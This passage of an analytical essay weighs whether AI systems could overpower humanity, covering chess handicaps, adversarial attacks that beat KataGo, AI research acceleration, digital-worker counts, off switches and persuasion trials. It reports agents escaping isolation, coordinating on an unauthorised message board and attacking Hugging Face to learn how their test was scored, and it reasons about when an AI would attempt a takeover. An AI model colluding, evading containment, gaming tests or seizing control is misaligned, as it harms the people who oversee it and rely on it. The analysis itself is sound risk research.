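Here D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. If the two ratings are equal, D is 0 and the expected score is 1/2. The strongest humans are rated about 2,850 and the best chess programs about 3,650. D is therefore 800 for the human, whose expected score is 1/(1 + 10²), or about 0.01. In a hundred games against such a program, the best human player might draw two and lose the rest. A decent club player would do about as well against the best human.

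These figures are approximate, since engines earn their ratings mostly by playing other engines. They also apply only when both sides start with the same pieces. In 2007, the engine Rybka started every game a pawn down against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest and still won the match 5½–2½. In 2020, the engine Komodo started without a knight, which is worth about three pawns, and lost 5–1 to the grandmaster David Smerdon.

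The Elo formula predicts a score of five out of six for a player rated about 280 points above the opponent. Smerdon achieved that score despite being rated around 900 points below Komodo, so Komodo's missing knight was worth nearly 1,200 points, although six games are too few to make this estimate precise.

The size of the handicap an engine can overcome depends on the conditions. The developers of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, trained versions to play with missing pieces. Ordinary engines choose moves as if the opponent will reply perfectly, which works poorly for a side that can win only if the opponent goes wrong. The new versions learned to keep the position complicated and wait for mistakes. In blitz games of a few minutes each, the version without a knight won most of its games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. The version without a queen, a piece worth about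 nine pawns, can beat many club players at blitz, but a grandmaster with time to think should beat it comfortably.

Skill can make up for a lack of resources only up to a point, which depends on how well the other side uses what it has. In chess, an extra queen is enough for a grandmaster to beat a much stronger opponent, but often not enough for a beginner. Humanity would start a conflict with an AI system with a far larger advantage, since it owns the factories, armies and power stations. But humanity doesn't usually use its resources as well as a grandmaster uses a queen, as its slow progress against smallpox showed.

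Chess also understates the power of greater intelligence in some ways and overstates it in others. A player can't make new pieces, buy the opponent's or persuade them to change sides, and both players can see the whole board and know that the game has started. Outside chess, a side that begins with little can earn money, invent weapons and find allies before anyone notices a contest, so the odds games are too reassuring. But a chess engine knows the rules perfectly and can check millions of positions before it moves. Nobody has such an exact model of a country or an economy, so a machine would lose much of that advantage. Humans could also change the rules, which a chess player isn't allowed to do, for example by switching the machine off.

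### Go programs with a blind spot

Very strong players can have surprising weaknesses. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. In their later tests, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, even though amateurs could beat it. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it then slowly surrounded. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

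Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, learned the trick. In early 2023, he used it to beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games, without computer help during play.

Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences for Go programs in 2024. KataGo's developers had already trained it on examples of the attack, but a newly trained attacker still won 91% of the time. When the researchers put a program through repeated rounds of attack and defence, a new attacker won 81% of the time. A third program, which they built on a different kind of neural network, lost 78% of its games. The defences worked against the attacks they were designed for but not against new ones, most of which were variations on the same trick.

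These results count against the idea that a machine that is better on average must be better at everything. Humans might defeat a superintelligence through some weakness that no sensible opponent would have. But the researchers found this weakness through millions of practice games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and people had not found it unaided in the years since Go programs overtook them. People could perhaps search for weaknesses this way in an AI system they had built and still had copies of, but not in one that kept changing or had hidden its abilities, nor in visiting aliens.

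### Whether bottlenecks slow AI research

AI research is a test of how much intelligence helps when other resources are scarce. AI companies now have a great deal of machine labour, but each experiment also needs expensive computing power. If bottlenecks are as strong as Thorstad and other sceptics expect, progress should speed up much less than the supply of labour has grown.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that AI agents at the company worked fewer total hours than its researchers until June, but 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August. The agents still needed a lot of supervision. People stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expected overall progress to be slower than these numbers suggest, because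 the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' time, and computing power would remain limited.

In November, the company followed this with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers may have started giving the agents different tasks, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI still described humans as "central to AI development".

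The number of experiments is a more direct measure of progress than hours of work. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user noted that in OpenAI's charts, the amount of code each contributor changed had risen about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. A bottleneck would produce this pattern, though researchers might also be running better experiments rather than more of them.

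OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff gets as much done as a full team without agents, the agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. This is a large effect for a tool, but much smaller than the growth in code.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, went further in an interview published in late November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But the article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than AI building them alone. An executive's opinion is also weaker evidence than OpenAI's figures.

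The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from a third company, Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff working inside the company for eleven weeks. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But outsiders can't check the reasoning properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

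A pseudonymous writer offers a rival explanation in a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), pointing out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering, and that coding agents were then too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's jump came about a year later and may just be the effect of the same technique, adopted later. Data from the research group Epoch AI fit the first part of this account. On its index of AI capabilities, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without such training.

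If METR is right, though, its estimate supports the bottleneck theory as well as the claim that AI is speeding up research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would require. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In her simple model, software improves at a rate that depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments:

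speed of software progress = √(labour × computing power)

If AI makes researchers ten times as productive and computing power stays the same, software improves about 3.2 (√10) times as fast. If half of normal AI progress comes from software and half from larger training runs, which don't speed up, overall progress becomes (3.2 + 1)/2, or about 2.1, times as fast. Cotra also allows for good ideas becoming harder to find, and estimates, with great uncertainty, that doubling the pace of progress takes about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

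On these numbers, most of the extra labour is lost to bottlenecks, but the rest still adds an extra year of progress every year. Because better AI can do more research, the bottlenecks would have to tighten quickly to stop the process. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though he regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of this question. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is much more doubtful about such extrapolations. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, forecasts based on benchmarks give task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's agents manage in practice, and 41 times longer than those at Google manage.

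The companies' evidence therefore fits a middle position better than either extreme. Greater intelligence speeds up progress, but much less than proportionally, even in AI research. That field is an unusually favourable case because the work takes place on computers, many results arrive within days, and the companies are eager for AI to do more of it. An AI system trying to cure a disease or build an army would also have to wait for results from patients or output from factories.

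## Power through numbers, speed and coordination

An AI system might not have to be cleverer than people to overpower them. Humans came to control other animals largely by pooling what they knew, and copying software is much easier than raising and educating children. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes.

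### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky imagines an AI system that can do anything a person could do by working remotely from a computer, but nothing more. He assumes for the sake of argument that such systems want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do so, and asks whether they would win. He compares them to a population of highly skilled people on another planet, about as numerous as humanity and growing fast, who attack civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people would be right to fear these attackers even though they had no bodies on Earth.

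His numbers depend on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computation than running it. Whoever trains the first human-level system can therefore use the same amount of computation to run a great many copies:

copies running for a year = training computation / (computation per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. He adapted both figures from an earlier report by Cotra, choosing values that suit human-level AI arriving around 2036. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so each copy uses about 3.15 × 10²¹ operations in a year. The operations used for training would therefore be enough to run just over 300 million copies for a year.

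That is more than 100 times as many people as serve in the US armed forces and their reserves, and about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age. Karnofsky considers this number only a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and research ways to run on less computing power, until there were billions of them. He writes that "we've got a civilization-level problem" if something with human-like skills and a population close to humanity's wants to disempower people.

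### Criticism of the numbers

The training run of 10³⁰ operations could become affordable by 2036, though some readers doubted that anyone could pay for it. In 2021, a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so the run would have cost $10 trillion, or about a tenth of a year's world output. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the performance that a dollar buys has doubled about every two and a half years. Six doublings between 2021 and 2036 would cut the price to about $160 billion. This is a huge sum for one project, but companies' spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

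Others pointed out that a developer who spent its whole budget on training would have no money left to run copies. Karnofsky replied that investors who had funded the project when it was speculative would probably invest as much again once it worked.

The objection that nobody could make good use of so many workers at once is harder to answer. A manager who suddenly received a million new employees would have to work out what each should do and who should report to whom. New medicines would still need trials, and new machines would still need factories. Rival companies and governments would also be building similar systems, so the first developer might have the only such system for a year or two at most. These objections make a sudden takeover by one company's copies less likely, but they are weaker if the number of AI workers grows over several years and people learn to organise them.

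### The estimate with 2026 figures

Karnofsky's method gives far fewer copies when applied to real training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, 2,000 times fewer than Karnofsky assumed. If each copy uses 10¹⁴ operations per second, that much computation would run about 160,000 copies for a year.

But companies have far more computing power than a single training run uses. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) instead measures the work a company's chips do by counting tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day.

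To convert tokens into days of human work, one can start from the speed of thought. People think at about 380 words per minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By that measure, GPT-5 did the work of about 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for an hour of human work, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into an estimate of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain would have given only about 100,000 workers.

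OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips at the time, so each chip supported 14.6 workers. We can use that rate to update the estimate to mid-2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that just over 60 very large data centres, some of them still under construction, had the capacity of 12 million H100s, or about 27% of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of about 44 million. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), out of roughly 16 million in operation.

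| Quantity | Estimate for mid-2026 | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| World AI computing power | 44 million H100s | 12 million is 27% of the total |
| One leading company's share | 4.8 million H100s | 11%, like OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 |
| Chips that run models | 2.4 million H100s | Half, as at OpenAI in 2025 |
| Digital workers | 35 million | 14.6 per chip, as with GPT-5 |

This is about the number of people who work in the United Kingdom. Epoch AI's original figure is uncertain, so the true number could be anywhere from 2 million to 1.5 billion. If every AI chip in the world ran only such models, there would be about 640 million digital workers.

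The table assumes that a model costs as much to run as GPT-5 did, but Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped about thirteenfold a year since 2023. An hour's work that cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5 would cost between 8 and 77 cents a year later if prices for that work fell at the same rate. A company could therefore run many more workers of GPT-5's standard than the table shows, but companies spend much of the saving on more capable models that need more computation. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates growth in the capacity to run AI agents. Multiplying Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million by 4.6 gives 32 million, close to the table's figure, although both calculations start from the same estimate.

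A digital worker in this sense replaces a person only at tasks that AI can already do. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they attempted in October 2026, so 35 million digital workers could not do the jobs of 35 million people. The chips are also already in use. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so anyone who wanted to run millions of copies for their own project would have to take computing power from paying customers.

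AI workers therefore do not yet rival humanity in number, but they could soon. The computing power that chipmakers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If the world's total grew at that pace, it could run more than five billion digital workers in a little over two years. Growth at that pace is doubtful, however. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that the leading companies can't keep up their recent growth for long unless AI starts to transform the whole economy. Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies was far too high for the systems of 2026, but his general point does not depend on getting them all from one training run.

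### What copying and speed add

It takes more than 30 years to raise and train a surgeon, and the surgeon's skills are lost when they die. Once a company has trained one AI system, it can give every copy the same skills in the time it takes to transfer a file. It can also use lessons from one copy's work to train all the others. Epoch AI notes that if millions of digital workers learned on the job and shared what they learned, they could accumulate knowledge much faster than people do.

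In Henrich's model of culture, small populations lose skills because learners copy their teachers imperfectly. AI systems can be copied exactly, so a skill that one system has mastered need never be lost, however few copies there are. But progress in the model comes from the occasional learner who does better than their teacher. Identical copies don't vary in this way, so they have to improve through new experience or further training.

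Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose N advisers each estimate something, and any two advisers' errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Averaging the estimates is then only as good as averaging those of this many independent advisers:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation ρ between advisers' errors is 0.1, then 10,000 advisers are worth about ten independent ones, and only two if ρ is 0.5. Having many copies helps much more when they split up a job or try different approaches, because then they don't all need to be right. KataGo's blind spot suggests that an opponent who finds a flaw in one copy has found it in all of them.

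Faster thinking helps with work that people can't divide among themselves. Suppose a project takes 1,000 days of work, 100 of which have to happen one after another. With unlimited workers it would still take 100 days, but if those workers thought ten times faster, they could finish it in ten. People think at about eight tokens a second, according to Epoch AI, and commercial language models often produce 50 to 100. The models may need more tokens than a person to reach the same conclusion, so this doesn't make them six to twelve times faster at every task, and thinking faster doesn't shorten the time an experiment takes to run.

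Speed also trades off against numbers to some extent. The same chips might run 35 million workers at a human pace or 3.5 million at ten times that pace. The smaller group would often be more dangerous to an opponent because it could react to a move before people had finished discussing it.

### 10,000 agents and one theorem

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows how much AI agents can do through numbers and speed. About 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). They proved that under a smooth outside force, the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The agents worked a total of 880,000 hours, which would take a person working 2,000 hours a year 440 years. Even if only one hour in a hundred was useful, the useful hours would add up to more than four years of full-time work.

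The credit is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people came up with the central idea and the agents carried it out. In November, he and Alpöge released a proof of the harder case, in which there is no outside force. They found the proof with a great deal of help from AI, which shows that a few people with a good idea and AI assistance can go further than a much larger team of agents did.

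The project was also unusually easy to coordinate. OpenAI gave the agents a single goal and all the computers they needed, and the agents could use a proof checker to settle disagreements about whether a step was correct. Companies, armies and rebellions have no equivalent check, and their members often disagree about what they are trying to achieve. Even with these advantages, a team of 10,000 agents has to divide its work and limit who reports to whom, because any two agents could in principle need to talk to each other, which makes about 50 million possible pairs.

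AI systems trying to overpower people would have to agree on a goal and a plan, and trust one another to carry out the plan while people tried to stop them. Karnofsky assumes they could, though he says it is unclear whether AI systems would share many goals. He says the chance is reasonably high if developers build them all in much the same way.

Similar training might not be enough to make AI systems cooperate. Two copies of a system want the same thing if both want the best outcome for the world by the same standard, but they are rivals if each wants money for itself, just as two copies of a greedy person would fight over one bank account. Identical minds would predict each other more easily, which helps with cooperation, but an agent that knows its twin is ready to cheat has no reason to trust it.

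### Whether states and companies are already superhuman

Large groups of people already do things that no individual could. Bostrom's idea of a collective superintelligence extends this to groups far more capable than any that exist. The political theorist David Runciman argues in *The Handover* (2023) that states and corporations are powerful artificial agents that people have been living with for centuries.

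Runciman starts from Hobbes, who described the state as an artificial man. States and companies are made up of people, but they can act in ways that no member chose. They can own property, sign treaties, take on debts and outlive their members. In 2015, for example, the British government repaid its last First World War bonds, long after the ministers who had borrowed the money were dead. Runciman thinks that such durable, impersonal agents did much to make the modern world rich, and also gave it the means to destroy itself. On his account, people handed over a great deal of control to them long before conversational AI existed. He calls their rise a first singularity, with AI as a possible second.

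The East India Company is perhaps the most striking example. Its shareholders in London could not have conquered a single Indian town by themselves, but by the early nineteenth century this private business had an army of about 200,000 men and ruled much of India.

But the company's history also shows why the comparison with AI is imperfect. In 1857, many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and the next year the British government took over its territories. States and companies, like dictators, depend on soldiers, clerks, workers and taxpayers who can refuse to cooperate, so they are less powerful than a united humanity.

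Organisations also think at the pace of their members, who have to read reports and hold meetings. They are not always much cleverer than their members. In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. Kasparov won after four months. The crowd played far better than most of its members could have, but its size did not make it superhuman. Groups gain much more at tasks they can divide, such as building an aircraft carrier.

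Runciman's comparison is good evidence that an agent can be powerful without being conscious or having a single brain. It is much weaker evidence that people could live safely with AI, because the artificial agents humanity has lived with so far needed people. Taxes and elections gave rulers reasons to listen to their subjects, and even a dictator had to keep the army loyal. An organisation staffed by millions of AI workers could keep the advantages of a state or a company without needing people in this way. Runciman himself worries about what happens when states and corporations can rely on thinking machines instead of people.

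### Switching the machines off

AI software runs on hardware that people own. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Much of it is in enormous buildings that need their own power supplies and can't be moved. A few companies and governments could therefore shut down most of the world's AI. When OpenAI found in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service involved.

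Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but he expects that a large enough population of AI systems would find some way to protect itself from being switched off. He admits that his scenarios for this are speculative. The objection is strong for the systems of 2026, because there is no evidence that they could prevent a shutdown for long against determined opposition.

An off switch becomes a weaker safeguard as people come to rely on AI. It only works if someone notices that something is wrong, persuades the owners of the hardware to act, and is willing to do without the AI. Engineers know how to switch off a country's electricity grid, but no government would do so because of a suspicion, since hospitals and water pumps would stop too. If AI systems ran factories, banks and power stations, switching them off could be just as disruptive.

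Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to civil wars, in which people can go from obedience to open fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. A failed attempt by AI systems to seize control would also give rival countries an unusually strong reason to act together, because it would threaten almost everyone. The history of smallpox suggests that they might still take a long time to do so.

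### Whether rival AI systems would balance each other

If many companies and governments have powerful AI, all the other systems might resist an attack by one. Computing power is spread widely enough to make this plausible. By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. Together they had less than half of the world's total, so no single company's systems could have outnumbered everyone else's.

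In Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls this a reasonable reply to many frightening stories about AI. He thinks it fails if AI systems have goals that differ from people's and are willing to cooperate with each other, because then what matters is the total strength of AI against the total strength of humans. His argument depends on both conditions. Systems that served different owners faithfully, or had incompatible goals, would have no obvious reason to ally against humanity. They could even report each other's plots, as members of human conspiracies often do.

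A balance of power protects those who have power to contribute to it. In 1884 and 1885, rival European states met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. They remained rivals, and none dominated the rest, but no African state had a seat at the conference. Humans would be safer than those African states were if some of the strongest AI systems were reliably on their side, and if people kept enough control over resources for the other systems to need their support. Without those conditions, rivalry between stronger parties may do nothing to protect a weaker one. Gorillas in eastern Congo, for example, have suffered badly from decades of fighting between armed groups in their forests.

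## Which advantages would decide who controls the future

Numbers and speed help a group take control only if its members are good at something that brings control. A billion brilliant piano tuners would not threaten anyone. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI system could use to take over the world. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a guide for an online reading group, explains what each would be for:

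- Improving AI would let a system make itself more intelligent.
- Strategy would help it reach distant goals and overcome opposition.
- Persuasion, which Bostrom calls social manipulation, would win it support and help it escape human control.
- Hacking would let it steal computing power and money.
- Technological research would give it weapons and means of surveillance.
- Making money would pay for the rest.

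Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. A system that hacked better than any one person would not qualify if the world's security experts, using their own AI tools, could together keep it out.

### What each ability could achieve alone

Improving AI is the most general of the six advantages, because a system could use it to acquire the others. Grace gives the example of an AI that is good at AI research and builds its own social skills. But such a system would need computing power that other people own, so it would have to buy it, steal it or persuade people to provide it. This might be easy, since AI companies already give their systems a great deal of computing power to speed up research.

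A strategist with no resources can only give advice. Niccolò Machiavelli understood power better than most rulers of his time, but he lost his job in 1512 when the Medici family returned to Florence. He wrote *The Prince* partly in the hope of getting it back, but he never regained a comparable position.

Inventors often lose control of what they invent. In July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists on the Manhattan Project signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused published terms of surrender. Truman did not see it before the bombs fell. The scientists had made the weapon possible, but the army controlled the bombs and the aircraft. An AI system that designed a new weapon would likewise need someone to build it, or factories of its own.

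Hacking can cause enormous damage without giving the attacker control. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world and did about $10 billion of damage. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, which took ten days. The attackers had stopped Maersk from working, but they never gained the ability to run it. To keep control of a computer network, an attacker has to stay hidden or make people afraid to disconnect it, and both take more than technical skill.

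Money can buy almost anything for sale, but only while other people respect the owner's property. One commenter on Grace's guide worried that an AI could trade shares well enough to gather trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would sooner close its stock markets for good than let one trader win everything. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when police arrested him in 2003. He spent ten years in prison, and the state ended up with most of his oil company. In the discussion below Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought that with AI, too, other people were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to steal everyone else's.

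Persuasion comes closest to being enough to gain control by itself, because people already own the factories, weapons and computers. A political leader without an army can gain one by persuading soldiers to obey. But a persuader also needs strategy to know whom to persuade and what to ask them for. An AI system would also have to compete with other persuaders, since a general who listens to it also listens to colleagues and family.

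### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination" against all opposition. This is close to the definition of being more powerful than humanity, except that the holder could also be a country or a company.

An advantage would have to be extremely large to decide who controls the future. Readers of *Superintelligence 7* argued about whether the United States had such an advantage in 1945, when no other country had nuclear weapons. One thought that the US could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities before the Soviet Union could recover. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing a large part of its territory and industry to Germany, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The second reader has the better case. The US had only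 about nine bombs in the middle of 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, so the US monopoly was probably too small and too brief to be a decisive strategic advantage.

Yampolskiy argues that superiority in a few strategic areas would be enough to make an AI dangerous, but does not say which areas. The researcher Kaj Sotala develops a similar idea in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018). Sotala calls such abilities crucial capabilities, and discusses social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How capable an AI would have to be in each depends on the defences against it. For example, a disease that would devastate one country might do little harm in another with better vaccines.

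An AI could be dangerous without being able to take control. Superiority in one field could plausibly be enough for what Sotala calls a "major strategic advantage", the ability to cause a global catastrophe with at least ten million deaths. Lasting control needs abilities that make up for each other's weaknesses. An AI that was far better than everyone at both persuasion and strategy might manage with mediocre engineering, because it could get engineers to work for it. It is harder to see how one that excelled only at hacking and biology could govern anything. Yampolskiy's claim is therefore convincing about danger, and plausible about control if the few fields are the right ones.

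An AI system that wanted control might also act before it had a decisive advantage. Suppose it would have a 10% chance of success today and a 60% chance in a year, but there is a 90% chance that a rival AI will take over within that year. Waiting would cut its chance of success to 6% (0.6 × 0.1). Sotala points out that such a system would do better to act immediately, even though it would probably fail. A failed attempt could still kill many people.

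### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might gain a decisive advantage without fighting if its economy became much larger than all the others combined. The research organisation Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how this could happen. Today, two countries that grow at the same percentage rate stay the same relative size. If AI and robots could do all the work, a larger output would pay for more workers, which would raise the growth rate itself. Forethought illustrates this with the equation:

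Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years, and k is a constant that sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and everyone else with 40%, and k is set so that the leader's output would become infinite after 50 years. The leader would have 67% of world output after 25 years, 86% after 45 years and 98% after 49.5 years. Real growth would hit physical limits long before infinity, but by then the leader might already be far ahead.

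The model leaves out trade. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded with one another, they would form the larger bloc and outgrow the US. The leader therefore needs to start with more than half of world output, alone or with allies. Forethought considers the strongest objection to be that other countries could copy the leader's technology. China and Japan both grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting methods that other countries had spent decades developing. Forethought concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to keep its technology to itself. RAND, a policy research organisation, describes the same disagreement between people who expect rivals to catch up by imitation and those who think AI could let a leader entrench its position.

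A single company would have a harder time. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of it and doubled its holdings every month would pass that total in nine months. At one doubling a year, which Forethought originally considered more realistic soon after AGI arrives, it would take about nine years. Forethought now thinks faster growth is more plausible. These calculations ignore the possibility that other countries, or the company's own government, would use force to stop it, which Khodorkovsky's experience suggests is a large omission.

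### Persuasion in controlled trials

By 2025, researchers had compared AI with people on some of these abilities. In a trial that Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues published that year, 1,242 Americans took part in an online quiz that paid for correct answers. A persuader chatted with each quiz taker and argued for either the right answer or a wrong one. The persuader was either a person, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024. Quiz takers chose the AI's answer 67.5% of the time and the human persuader's answer 59.9% of the time. When the AI argued for wrong answers, it lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as people did.

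Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger trial in Britain, also published in 2025. Nearly 77,000 people discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. On average, a conversation moved people's opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. A version the researchers had optimised for persuasion moved them by about 16 points, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the argument to the person made little difference. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the most persuasive versions also made more false ones.

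People are harder to persuade when they already have strong views. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters talk to an AI that argued for one of the candidates. The AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That shift is several times the usual effect of a political advertisement, but very few of these people would have changed their vote.

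Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at persuading others to act against their own interests. The quiz is slight evidence against this prediction, since people who believed the AI's false arguments lost money. But the sums were small, and the human persuaders were ordinary members of the public without AI assistance. The political trials measured opinions rather than actions that required a sacrifice, and the participants had agreed to have the conversation. The results show that AI can be more persuasive than a typical person, but persuading a general to stage a coup would be much harder.

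### Forecasting, security and long tasks

Strategy depends partly on forecasting, which is easier to score. Researchers often use the Brier score:

(probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, which gives AI models and people the same questions about future events. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081 after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions, where lower is better. The best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute calculated that if models kept improving at the same rate, they would match superforecasters around November 2026, though it could happen any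 time between the end of 2025 and early 2028.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting was therefore still correct in late 2025, but the gap was small and closing. People can also use AI to forecast better. In an earlier experiment with 991 participants, Schoenegger and colleagues found that an AI assistant made the participants' forecasts about a quarter more accurate. But Yampolskiy expects that people will eventually contribute nothing to such partnerships and only slow them down, as happened in chess.

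Chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be. If an event has a 70% probability, a perfect forecaster will give it 70% and get an average Brier score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3). Nobody can do better without information that changes the odds. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of election forecasting. But a strategist also tries to change what happens, and accuracy at forecasting elections doesn't measure that ability.

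AI's progress in security is easier to see. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. Together, the seven finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

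In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity ability used such skills to break into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. The agents found a way in and organised themselves, two things a takeover would require, but OpenAI still owned the hardware they ran on.

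The same skills also help defenders, who can use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Whether AI favours attackers or defenders depends partly on how quickly people install the fixes. A hospital that can't safely interrupt its systems may leave a known flaw open for months.

METR's best-known measurements track the length of tasks that AI can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and test AI models on the same ones. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

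A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model is reliable for 27 hours. In METR's early data, the odds of success roughly halved each time the length of a task doubled. This gives a simple approximation:

chance of success = h / (h + t)

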